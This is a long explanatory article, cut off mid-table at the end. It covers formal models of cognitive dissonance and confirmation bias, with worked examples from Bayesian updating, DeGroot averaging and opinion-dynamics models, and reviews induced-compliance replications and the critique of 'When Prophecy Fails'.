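# Cognitive dissonance and confirmation bias in formal models of belief change

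## What are cognitive dissonance, confirmation bias and an update rule?

Cognitive dissonance is inconsistency among a person's beliefs, or between those beliefs and the person's actions or other people's views. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists first described both ideas in words. Economists, physicists, psychologists and computer scientists have since written them as update rules. An update rule is an equation that calculates a person's next belief from their current belief and new input, such as a piece of evidence or a friend's opinion.

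### Festinger's theory

The American social psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. The theory describes relations between "cognitions", meaning any knowledge, opinion or belief about the world, oneself or one's own behaviour. Considered apart from everything else a person thinks, two cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other and dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. They are irrelevant if neither has any bearing on the other, as with the speed of the mail to Paris and the weather that suits Iowa corn.

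"Follows from" has a looser meaning here than in logic. In one of Festinger's examples, a person feels afraid despite knowing that only friends are nearby. The fear doesn't contradict the knowledge, but one wouldn't expect it. Because expectations vary with culture and experience, Festinger allowed that two cognitions might be dissonant for one person but not for another.

Two things set the size of the dissonance. One is how important the cognitions are to the person. The other is the share of relevant cognitions that clash with the one in question, with each cognition counting in proportion to its importance. As a formula:

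dissonance = (summed importance of the dissonant cognitions) ÷ (summed importance of all the relevant cognitions)

Suppose a smoker believes that smoking damages health and gives that belief an importance of 8. The smoker also has three reasons to continue: enjoyment (3), keeping weight down (2) and company (1). The dissonance with the cognition "I smoke" is then 8 ÷ (8 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 57%. Festinger described several ways to reduce dissonance, and we can use the formula to calculate the effect of each.

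| What the smoker does | Dissonant weight | Consonant weight | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Adds a consonant belief ("the research is flawed", importance 4) | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Quits, so that the two sides swap | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| Trivializes: health now matters only half as much | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Drops the belief that smoking does damage | 0 | 6 | 0% |

Quitting leaves a good deal of dissonance, because the ex-smoker still remembers the pleasures of smoking. Festinger made the same point about decisions in general: the rejected option keeps its good features. He also held that dissonance is greater when the matter is more important. The formula doesn't reflect this, because multiplying every importance by ten leaves the percentages unchanged, so a usable equation has to correct for it.

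Festinger's claim about motive makes this a theory of belief change. He held that dissonance is uncomfortable, that the discomfort pushes people to reduce the dissonance much as hunger pushes them to eat, and that the push is stronger when the dissonance is larger. He did not claim that people always succeed in reducing it. In the most famous test, in 1959, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid people to praise a dull task.

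Festinger used "dissonance" for both an inconsistency and the unpleasant feeling it produces. In *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, Vaidis and Bran (2019) compare this to having a single word for food deprivation and hunger, and complain that psychologists still confuse the inconsistency with the feeling. The distinction matters for modelling because a person can get rid of the feeling without resolving the inconsistency, for instance by denying responsibility for what happened. From here on, "dissonance" means the inconsistency, and "felt dissonance" means the discomfort.

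### Confirmation bias and its three parts

The psychologist Raymond Nickerson wrote the standard review of confirmation bias, *Confirmation Bias* (1998). He uses the term for several habits, and restricts it mostly to unwitting ones. Someone with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a defence lawyer, who does it deliberately as part of the job.

Confirmation bias covers three habits that a formal model has to represent separately, because they act at different moments. The first is selective exposure, in which a person chooses which evidence or sources to encounter. The second is biased assimilation, in which the person judges evidence that supports their view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. Charles Lord and colleagues made this habit famous in 1979 with an experiment on opinions about the death penalty. The third is biased memory. In work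 by Deanna Kuhn that Nickerson describes, children and young adults who had seen evidence against a favourite theory later remembered the theory and evidence as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others their own theory.

Bias in memory is the hardest of the three to establish. People usually recall more reasons for their own side of a controversy than for the other side, but Nickerson notes that they may have taken that side because more reasons for it came to mind.

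### Why these are two ideas

Dissonance and confirmation bias are easy to confuse, partly because Festinger's own theory links them. He expected people with dissonant beliefs to seek agreeable information, avoid disagreeable information, and misread any disagreeable information they came across by accident. In his theory, confirmation bias is one way people reduce dissonance.

Cognitive dissonance is a motive to restore consistency, while confirmation bias is a distortion in how people handle evidence, and each can occur without the other. A smoker who reads the medical research fairly, feels terrible and quits has reduced dissonance without confirmation bias. So has a person who says something insincere in public and then gradually comes to believe it, because there was no new evidence to distort.

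Confirmation bias also seems to occur without dissonance. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the experimenter gives the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. People typically guess "successive even numbers", test the guess with more successive even numbers, hear "yes" each time and grow confident. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", no such test can expose the mistake. Nobody has a stake in a rule about number triplets, so it's hard to see what discomfort these people could be avoiding. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that the choice of a triplet doesn't reveal the intention behind it. Someone who offers 3-5-7 may be trying to confirm "numbers going up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". This is a fair criticism of Wason's puzzle, but Nickerson, who also reviewed many other experiments, concluded that the motivated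 and unmotivated forms of the bias are both well documented.

### Bayes' rule

Most psychological update rules modify two older ones. The first, Bayes' rule, concerns evidence. *Integrating social and cognitive aspects of belief dynamics* (Galesic, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) describes Bayesian learning as a standard normative approach, meaning an account of how people ought to combine information, whether or not they do.

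The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a person gives a claim a probability of 20%, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a food additive is harmful. A study then reports illness in rats. Such a result would turn up 60% of the time if the additive were harmful and 20% of the time if it were harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying Ruth's prior odds of 0.25 by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of about 43%.

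Sam, who starts at 80%, reads the same study. His odds go from 4 to 12, a probability of about 92%. Ruth and Sam both move in the same direction, as they must if they agree on the likelihood ratio. More evidence of this kind brings them together. After five independent studies, each person's odds have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so Ruth is at 98.4% and Sam at 99.9%. Two people can still move further apart after seeing the same evidence (divergence). Someone who starts at 1% goes to only about 3% after the first study, while Ruth goes from 20% to 43%, so the gap between them grows from 19 points to 40. But this simple version of the rule cannot explain why the same study would raise one person's probability and lower the other's.

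Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. If the rats would fall ill 60% of the time whether or not the additive were harmful, the study is not evidence either way. According to Nickerson, people often consider only how probable the evidence would be if they were right, and forget to ask how probable it would be if they were wrong. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom argued in 1983 that much of what is called confirmation bias is this one omission. If so, much of the bias is a calculation error, and a model of that part needs no term for what people want to believe.

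### The averaging rule

The second standard rule concerns other people's opinions. Its usual name is the DeGroot rule, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, though the psychologist John French had an early version of it in 1956. A person's next opinion is a weighted mean of the opinions the person hears, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

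Three colleagues disagree about how much of a budget of 100 to spend on training. Ana wants 80, Ben wants 20 and Cleo wants 40. Ana and Cleo never talk to each other. Each gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter to each of theirs. After one round, Ana is at ½(80) + ½(20) = 50, Ben is at ¼(80) + ½(20) + ¼(40) = 40, and Cleo is at ½(20) + ½(40) = 30.

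| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 41.25 | 40 | 38.75 |

The gap between Ana and Cleo halves every round, and all three opinions converge to 40. This is lower than the plain mean of their starting opinions, about 46.7, because everybody listens to Ben, which gives him twice the influence of either of the others. The final opinion is ¼(80) + ½(20) + ¼(40) = 40.

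These three people are not a special case. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies groups of any size that average in this way. An extended abstract of the same work, *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, uses a standard theorem about when the process settles down. The network must be strongly connected, so that a chain of listening leads from anyone to anyone else. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out opinions that cycle forever, as they would if two people swapped views each round. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion. When both conditions hold, everyone converges on a single opinion, whatever the opinions were at the start.

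People who reach agreement can still be wrong. Golub and Jackson show that a large society of people who average each other's opinions converges on the truth only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero as the society grows. If Ben holds half the influence in a group of three, an error of 10 points in his starting opinion shifts the group's final figure by 5, however long they talk.

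The order in which people revise their opinions can change the result. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) distinguishes synchronous models, where everyone updates at once, from asynchronous ones, where only some people update at each step. The table is synchronous. If Ben revises his opinion first in every round, and Ana and Cleo then respond to his revised opinion, the same weights and starting opinions lead to about 46.7 instead of 40.

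### From consensus to psychology

Most large societies are well connected in the sense that the consensus theorem requires, so the theorem implies that their members will come to agree. Yet people in these societies still disagree about taxes, vaccines and God. Galesic and colleagues ask why societies sometimes reach consensus about an issue and sometimes splinter.

Models can produce lasting disagreement without psychology. Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, keeps the averaging but lets the network change at random, and finds that disagreement can then last even in well-connected groups. But many modellers doubted the averaging assumption itself. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review the alternatives. In some models, people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Modellers usually justify this by confirmation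 bias or biased assimilation. In others, people who hear an opinion far from their own move away from it.

Starnini and colleagues also list the reduction of dissonance among the psychological reasons for averaging. Both uses have some support in Festinger, who named three ways to deal with someone who disagrees: change one's own opinion, change theirs, or reject the person. Averaging fits the first. Ignoring or cutting off the other person fits the third, and a population that does enough of that can stay divided indefinitely. So knowing that people reduce dissonance isn't enough to predict whether a society will agree or split. The prediction also depends on details that the verbal theory left open.

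One of those details is which cognitions are inconsistent with each other. Festinger admitted that nobody could list all of a person's cognitions, and that it is sometimes impossible to say in advance whether two of them clash. In his example, a gambler keeps losing and keeps backing the same side, but these two facts are dissonant only if the gambler wants to win. A modeller, however, has to specify which pairs of beliefs conflict before calculating anything.

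A modeller also has to choose how discomfort grows with distance. Festinger thought that a larger difference of opinion produces more dissonance, but that doesn't determine how fast dissonance grows. If it grows in proportion to distance, an opinion 40 points away is four times as uncomfortable as one 10 points away, and the pull towards agreement is the same at both distances. If it grows with the square of the distance, the farther opinion is sixteen times as uncomfortable and pulls four times as hard. A modeller might also assume that people stop caring beyond some distance, so that there is no pull at all.

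Last, something has to give way, and the equation must settle what. Galesic and colleagues offer one way to do it. Imagine someone deciding whether genetically modified food is safe. This person's other beliefs about food favour "safe" with a weight of 0.8, but friends favour it with a weight of only 0.3. The dissonance of each possible answer is its squared distance from those weights. For "safe" against the person's own beliefs that is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, and against the friends' beliefs it is 0.98. For "unsafe" the two figures are 1.28 and 0.18. A number w between 0 and 1 sets how much the friends count:

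total dissonance = (1 − w) × personal dissonance + w × social dissonance

With w at 0.5, "safe" has a total dissonance of 0.53 and "unsafe" has 0.73. A second parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses the less dissonant answer, and with β at 10 the probability of believing "safe" is 88%. If w rises to 0.7 while the person's friends and the theory of dissonance stay the same, the totals become 0.71 and 0.51, and the probability of believing "safe" drops to 12%.

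Festinger's answer was that the cognition less resistant to change gives way, which is sensible but leaves the problem of measuring resistance. As Vaidis and Bran point out, people can also trivialize the matter or deny responsibility for it instead of changing a belief, and psychologists know very little about what makes a person choose one response over another.

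## Do people change their beliefs to fit what they have done?

Festinger expected that when a belief conflicts with something people have already done, they will often change the belief, because they can't undo the action. Economists, political scientists and physicists have turned this idea into update rules. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people argue for something they oppose. The largest of these, from 2024, confirmed only one of its two main predictions.

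### Choosing a comfortable belief

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published "The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance", a model in which people partly choose what to believe. They prefer some beliefs to others, can influence which ones they hold (for instance by choosing their sources), and keep a belief once they have it. The main example is a dangerous job. Workers like to think of themselves as sensible, and sensible people don't take jobs that might maim them, so workers are tempted to believe that the job is safe. A worker who believes this won't buy safety equipment when it becomes available.

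A simplified version has two periods. The true chance of an accident is q, and an accident costs L. The worker chooses to believe that the chance is b, which can be anything from 0 to q. Fear costs F × b in each period that the worker spends unprotected. Nobody sells equipment in the first period. In the second period it costs s, and the worker buys it if b × (L + F) is at least s, because that is what going without it seems to cost. The worker picks the belief with the lowest total cost, which is

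- F × b + s for a belief that leads to buying the equipment
- 2 × F × b + q × L for a belief that doesn't

First-period accidents cost the same whatever the worker believes, so we can leave them out. Suppose q is 10%, L and F are both 1,000, and the equipment costs 80.

| Belief about the danger | Fear, period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | 100 | buys for 80 | 180 |
| 4% (the lowest that still leads to buying) | 40 | buys for 80 | 120 |
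| 0% | 0 | expected accident loss of 100 | 100 |

The worker settles on 0% and goes without equipment that costs 80 and would save 100 on average. If the price drops to 60, a belief of 3% is enough to make the worker buy. The total of the price and the burden of fear then falls to 90, so the worker is better off staying slightly afraid. With these numbers, the worker buys only if the price is below about 67. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring safety equipment can make workers better off, even when they were free to buy it themselves.

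In this model, people deceive themselves less when self-deception does them more harm, which Festinger's theory doesn't imply. The model is also awkward because the worker has to know the real danger well enough to weigh it, and then stop knowing it.

### Preferences that follow choices

The political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen published a simpler idea in 2018, in "Explaining Preferences from Behavior". A person acts, and then shifts their preferences to justify the action. Shifting has a cost too, so the person goes only part of the way. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance, the person picks the new preference x that minimizes

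k(x − a)² + c(x − x₀)²

where x₀ is the old preference, a is the position that the action implies, k is the strength of the need for justification and c is the cost of changing. The answer is

x = x₀ + [k ÷ (k + c)] × (a − x₀)

This is the averaging rule again, except that the person is averaging with their own past behaviour instead of a friend's opinion.

Suppose two voters are at 48 and 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two parties are at 20 and 80. Each voter supports the nearer party. If k is 1 and c is 3, each then moves a quarter of the way towards that party, to 41 and 59. After another election they are at about 36 and 64. The voters started 4 points apart and are now about 28 apart, though neither has learned anything new about politics. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen apply the same reasoning to ethnic violence, where people who have attacked members of another group become more hostile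 to that group.

The equation treats an order and a free decision alike. Many later dissonance researchers would object, because someone acting under orders already has an excuse and doesn't need to change their mind. To account for this, the equation would need a larger k for people who felt free and a k close to zero for people who felt forced.

### Private opinions and public ones

*Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron, 2024) describes a model in which each person has a public and a private opinion. Each opinion is either "yes" or "no", and nobody can see anyone else's private opinion. The model updates one randomly chosen person at a time, in two steps.

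1. The person speaks. With probability p they act independently and say what they privately think. Otherwise they meet a panel of q other people. A person whose two opinions agree adopts the panel's opinion in public if the panel is unanimous. A person whose two opinions differ goes back to saying what they really think if at least one panel member says it too.
2. The person thinks. With probability p they reconsider independently, and reverse their private opinion half the time. Otherwise they meet a new panel. They adopt its opinion in private only if the panel is unanimous and they are already saying the same thing in public.

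The last condition is new. In an earlier model by Arkadiusz Jędrzejewski and colleagues, a unanimous panel could change a person's private opinion regardless of what that person was saying in public, so someone could keep saying "yes" while privately switching to "no". Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron ruled this out because it creates dissonance.

Suppose Dana thinks "no" and says "no" in a firm where 80% of people say "yes". Panels have three members, and p is 0.1. The chance that a panel is unanimous for "yes" is 0.8³, or 51%, so Dana starts saying "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.512, or 46%. She can then come to believe it through a second unanimous panel, which gives a combined chance of 21%, or through independent reconsideration, which adds 5 points, for a total of 26%. In the older model the figure is 51%, because one unanimous panel is enough.

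Preventing this kind of dissonance therefore makes private opinions harder to shift. The long-run share of people who privately think "yes" depends on y, the share who say it:

private share = [p/2 + (1 − p)² × y^(2q)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)² × (y^(2q) + (1 − y)^(2q))]

The exponent is 2q because a private conversion requires two unanimous panels. A second equation determines y. When we solve both equations for panels of three and p = 0.23, a society that begins with everyone saying and thinking "yes" ends up with about 93% saying it and 81% thinking it. A society that begins evenly split stays evenly split.

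The group's state now depends on its history, which physicists call hysteresis. If p rises from 0.23 to 0.3 in the agreeing society, agreement collapses into an even split. Lowering p back to 0.23 doesn't restore agreement. It returns only when p falls below about 0.21, and the group may then agree on "no". Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron found hysteresis with panels of three or more, whereas in the older model it appeared only with panels of at least five. They suggest that people who avoid rationalizing their public statements could make consensus easier to reach. This result is about the model, and they don't claim that their new rule is more realistic than the old one.

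### The early experiments

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20, a lot of money in 1959, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. After Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 people's answers, each group had 20 members. The average rating was 1.35 among students paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 reduced their dissonance by deciding that the tasks had been quite fun.

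Later studies mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid, and had them write an essay against their own opinion instead of telling a lie. Psychologists call this method induced compliance. In the high-choice group, the experimenter stresses that writing the essay is voluntary. In the low-choice group, the experimenter tells people to write it. If having no choice gives people an excuse for what they wrote, the high-choice group should change its opinion more.

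Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran one version in 1983, with students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus. They measured opinions beforehand, which many such studies don't do. Ten students had high choice about writing an essay in favour of the ban, ten had low choice about writing one in favour, and ten had high choice about writing one against it. The first group changed its opinion most. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) put the effect at d = 2.40 in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Here d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 2.40 means that 99% of one group is above the other group's average. Typical effects in social psychology are around 0.3 or 0.4, and two reviews of induced compliance put its average effect at 0.81 and 0.51. With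 ten people per group, an estimate as high as 2.40 is probably due in good part to luck.

### The 39-laboratory replication

Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, recruiting 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They fixed the design and main analyses before collecting any data, and outside experts reviewed both.

In most laboratories, the students were told that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees, and that a committee had enough arguments against the increase and now wanted arguments in favour. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely up to the student, who then signed a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told the student to begin. A third group, also with high choice, wrote about other policies that future committees should look at. This neutral essay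 replaced Croyle and Cooper's essay in favour of the writer's own view, since arguing for that view might have strengthened it. All students had up to five minutes to write.

The researchers excluded people who guessed the purpose of the study, people who didn't expect to be at the university the following year, and one laboratory that lost more than a quarter of its participants. This left 3,822 people, of whom 2,724 had also given their opinion in an earlier survey.

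| Average score | Opposed essay, high choice | Opposed essay, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

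The choice instructions made the high-choice group feel much freer than the low-choice group (d = 0.77), as intended. But the two groups ended up with practically the same opinion. The difference was d = −0.03, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.04) allows only a tiny effect in the expected direction. Excluding people who hadn't followed the essay instructions made no real difference, and neither did averaging four questions about the policy instead of using one. Results didn't vary significantly between laboratories.

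High-choice students who argued for the unpopular policy did support it more afterwards than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26). Support in the neutral group also rose by about half a point, probably because the students started at 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1, so their answers had little room to fall. Arguing for the policy accounts for the remaining half-point or so of the first group's increase.

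Arguing for the policy also made people more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. If discomfort drives the change, we might expect the most uncomfortable people to change most, but among high-choice writers, those who reported more discomfort supported the policy less. Two other possible explanations weaken this evidence against the theory. The students rated their discomfort after giving their opinion, so those who had already changed their minds may have felt better and remembered less discomfort. Or firm opponents of the increase may have hated writing the essay and also kept their opinion.

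### The argument about choice

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice group had felt too free. Its average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. If these students thought they could have refused, they too had no excuse for what they did, and would have changed their opinions as much as the high-choice group did.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected 61 earlier studies that reported how free people had felt. The replication's low-choice group felt freer than most low-choice groups in those studies, but the low-choice groups in nine of them felt freer still, and researchers had interpreted those nine studies as support for dissonance theory. The objection also depends on the update rule. If opinion change increases steadily with freedom, a rise from 4.44 to 6.50 should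 have produced some extra change. For it to produce none, the effect of freedom has to level off somewhere below 4.44. Researchers have proposed both steady and all-or-nothing rules and have never settled which is right.

Two reanalyses then looked at how free each student said they had felt, regardless of the instructions they had received. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, found that people who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom of choice. According to the Harmon-Joneses' article *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), David Lishner also found that people who felt freer changed more.

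The researchers randomly assigned the choice instructions but not the feeling of freedom, so these results lack the main advantage of an experiment. Suppose half the students hate the fee increase, feel trapped by the task and don't change their minds. The other half mildly dislike the increase, feel freer and become a point more favorable to it. Students who felt freer would then have changed their minds more, even if freedom had no effect on anybody. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility. They also point out that among people who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed *less*, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

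The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, that the essays were too long, and that a short task beforehand had made the topic seem less important. The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the researchers never mention a pilot test. The researchers did test 15 possible essay topics, though that isn't the same as testing the whole procedure. Sleegers and colleagues reply that pandemic anxiety should also have wiped out the effect of the essay, but didn't. They add that if a few minutes of another activity can make dissonance disappear, dissonance must be rare in daily life, since people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

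In their 2026 article, the Harmon-Joneses ask why anyone would replicate a paper in which only one of two experiments had found the opinion change. The question is reasonable, but that mixed record is also a reason to trust the original result less. The rest of the older evidence isn't strong enough to settle the matter. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments that used essays and varied choice. These averaged about 17 people per group, and the researchers hadn't registered any of them in advance. Reliably detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86 people per group, and the largest groups in these experiments had 70. Unless the true effect is unusually large, many experiments of that size must have failed to find it, so a literature full of successes suggests that the failures went unpublished.

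### Did the essay writers simply persuade themselves?

Even the part that replicated may have little to do with dissonance. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase might find some of them convincing, which psychologists call self-persuasion.

Bayes' rule can represent self-persuasion without any term for discomfort. Suppose a student gives a 10% probability to the claim that the increase would be good for the university. The student writes three arguments in favour and treats each as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.24, which raises the probability to about 20%. A careful reasoner would discount the arguments, because the instructions asked for one side only and a student can usually come up with three arguments for anything. A student who forgets this will move towards the essay's position. The calculation doesn't include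 how freely the student agreed to write the essay, so self-persuasion predicts the replication's result, in which attitudes differed by essay but not by level of choice.

Another rival, Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, fits the results less well. Bem proposed that people infer their own opinions from what they do, much as an outsider would. An outsider learns less about someone's opinions from an essay that person had to write, so this theory also predicts that the low-choice group would change less.

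Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out self-persuasion. They note that it doesn't require discomfort or conflict, both of which their essay writers reported. But the students could have felt discomfort without it changing their minds. Raters scored how persuasive each student's arguments were, and although the published analysis doesn't use those scores, they may help to separate the explanations. If self-persuasion is the cause, students who wrote more persuasive arguments should have changed their views more.

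### Choosing between two things

Other experiments study ordinary decisions. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose between two to take home, and then asked for new ratings. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. A natural explanation from dissonance theory is that people play down the attractions of whatever they gave up. Psychologists had relied on this method, called the free-choice design, for half a century when Keith Chen and Jane Risen published a serious objection to it in 2010.

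Imagine that 100 people each give two posters a rating of 6. Ratings are a bit random, and each person really values one poster at 7 and the other at 5. When they choose, 75 people take the poster they really prefer, and 25 take the other one. They then rate both again, and this time their ratings match their real values on average. For 75 people, the chosen poster is now 2 points ahead. For the other 25 it is 2 points behind. The average gap is

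(75 × 2 − 25 × 2) ÷ 100 = 1 point in favour of the chosen poster

Nobody's taste has changed. The choice has just revealed preferences that the first ratings missed. But because the gap was zero before the choice, it looks as if choosing made people like the poster more.

Chen and Risen proved that this can happen whenever ratings are imperfect and choices partly reflect real preferences. The remedy is to have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. The later choice can't have affected those ratings, so any gap between chosen and rejected items in this group is an artefact. In the poster example, this gap would again be 1 point. Only a larger gap in the ordinary group would be evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen ran such an experiment and found a gap in the group that rated twice before choosing.

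Corrected experiments have nevertheless tended to find that choosing has a real effect. In a 2021 review of 43 of them, Maya Enisman and colleagues estimated an average effect of about d = 0.40. Tali Sharot and colleagues used another method in 2010, having people choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which, so that existing preferences couldn't guide the choice. People then gave higher ratings to the destinations they had supposedly chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them. This is some evidence that making the choice oneself matters, an effect the essay experiment failed to find. However, these studies are much smaller than the 2024 replication.

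### "When Prophecy Fails"

The most famous evidence for dissonance is the story of a failed prophecy. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when no saucers came, the committed members kept their faith and began trying to win converts, which they had hardly done before.

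*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months. In September, a magazine had printed a letter about the prophecy from Martin's follower Charles Laughead, and the researchers' own notes describe members trying hard to persuade five young visitors before the predicted date of the flood. There was therefore no clear jump in recruiting for dissonance to explain.

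The researchers had also interfered. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out. He came back and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin then wrote the message announcing that the group's goodness had prevented the flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. Researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

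Kelly's evidence about what happened to the members' beliefs is more mixed. The group broke up, and Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. Her later collected teachings don't defend the prophecy. Kelly calls this recanting, but Martin could also have been reinterpreting the prophecy to avoid admitting a mistake, which is roughly what a dissonance theorist would expect. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs who spoke to The Debrief, thinks Kelly might have paid more attention to this. He agrees that the study had ethical problems, but thinks its flaws damage the idea of dissonance less than Kelly does.

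The Harmon-Joneses make a similar defence, pointing out that the 1956 book listed five conditions that must hold before a failed prophecy strengthens belief, and that the theory never implied the effect would last forever. They also cite a controlled study from 1975, in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. Kelly, by contrast, lists several studies of other religious groups in which failed predictions reduced recruiting or conviction. A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, adds research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, and argues that people who go through such ordeals don't come to justify them in the way induced compliance predicts.

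Dissonance theory can be supported without this story, because the later experiments don't depend on it. But modellers should be wary of citing the story to justify an equation in which contrary evidence strengthens a committed person's belief. Even by the researchers' own account, they studied one small group and had no comparison group.

### What this means for the three rules

The essay result fits the plain form of Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's equation and gives a rough estimate of the size of the shift. The students started at 1.6, and the essay implied a position near the top of the scale, say 9. Writing it moved them about 0.53 points, or 7% of the distance. If voters also moved 7% of the distance, those at 48 and 52 would be at 46 and 54 after one election, instead of 41 and 59. Even 7% may be too high, since self-persuasion could account for some or all of it. The students also gave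 their opinions straight after writing, whereas voters drift apart over several elections only if each shift lasts until the next one.

Whether k should depend on freedom may vary with the kind of action. The replication gives no reason to make k depend on freedom when people argue for something they don't believe. Voting is more like choosing between two posters, and the blind-choice experiment suggests that who makes that kind of choice matters.

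None of these experiments tests the distinctive prediction of Akerlof and Dickens's model, that people deceive themselves less when they would lose more by being wrong. One student's opinion of tuition fees has almost no effect on what that student pays, so the student loses almost nothing by believing whatever is comfortable. A proper test would have to vary how much people lose by being wrong, for instance by having them argue that a product is safe and then selling them protection against it at different prices. The lack of an effect of choice is no problem for the simplified equation, because people can be as frightened in a job they were forced to take as in one they chose. It is more of a problem for the explanation that people want to see themselves as sensible, because they have a mistake to hide only if they chose the job.

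Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron's model fits the evidence on choice better than the classic theory does. In their model, people give in to unanimous pressure and may then come to believe what they are saying. Under the classic theory, the pressure should have served as an excuse and left private opinions unchanged. The students who were simply told to write changed their opinions as much as those who agreed to, which is closer to the model. But the model also requires a second unanimous panel before anyone changes their mind in private, and the essay writers changed theirs alone in a cubicle.

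## How do models represent conflict among a person's own beliefs?

Beliefs can conflict with each other as well as with actions. A parent might think that vaccines are safe but useless, or trust doctors but not the companies that supply them. Modellers represent such conflicts by treating beliefs as a network in which each link shows whether two beliefs support or oppose each other. They calculate how inconsistent the network is and use an update rule that makes changes that reduce inconsistency more likely than changes that increase it. In the main survey test, people with more inconsistent beliefs changed their answers slightly more. But the analysis left out the control group, which could have helped to show whether this difference reflected anything more than careless answering.

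### Balance theory

The oldest theory of this kind predates Festinger's. In 1946, the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider considered two people and something they both have an attitude toward. As Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Structural balance in complex networks*, his hypothesis was that people form friendly ties with those who share their attitude and hostile ties with those who don't. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later expressed this mathematically. Each of the three relations is assigned +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the triad is balanced if their product is +1.

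| Triad | Signs | Product |
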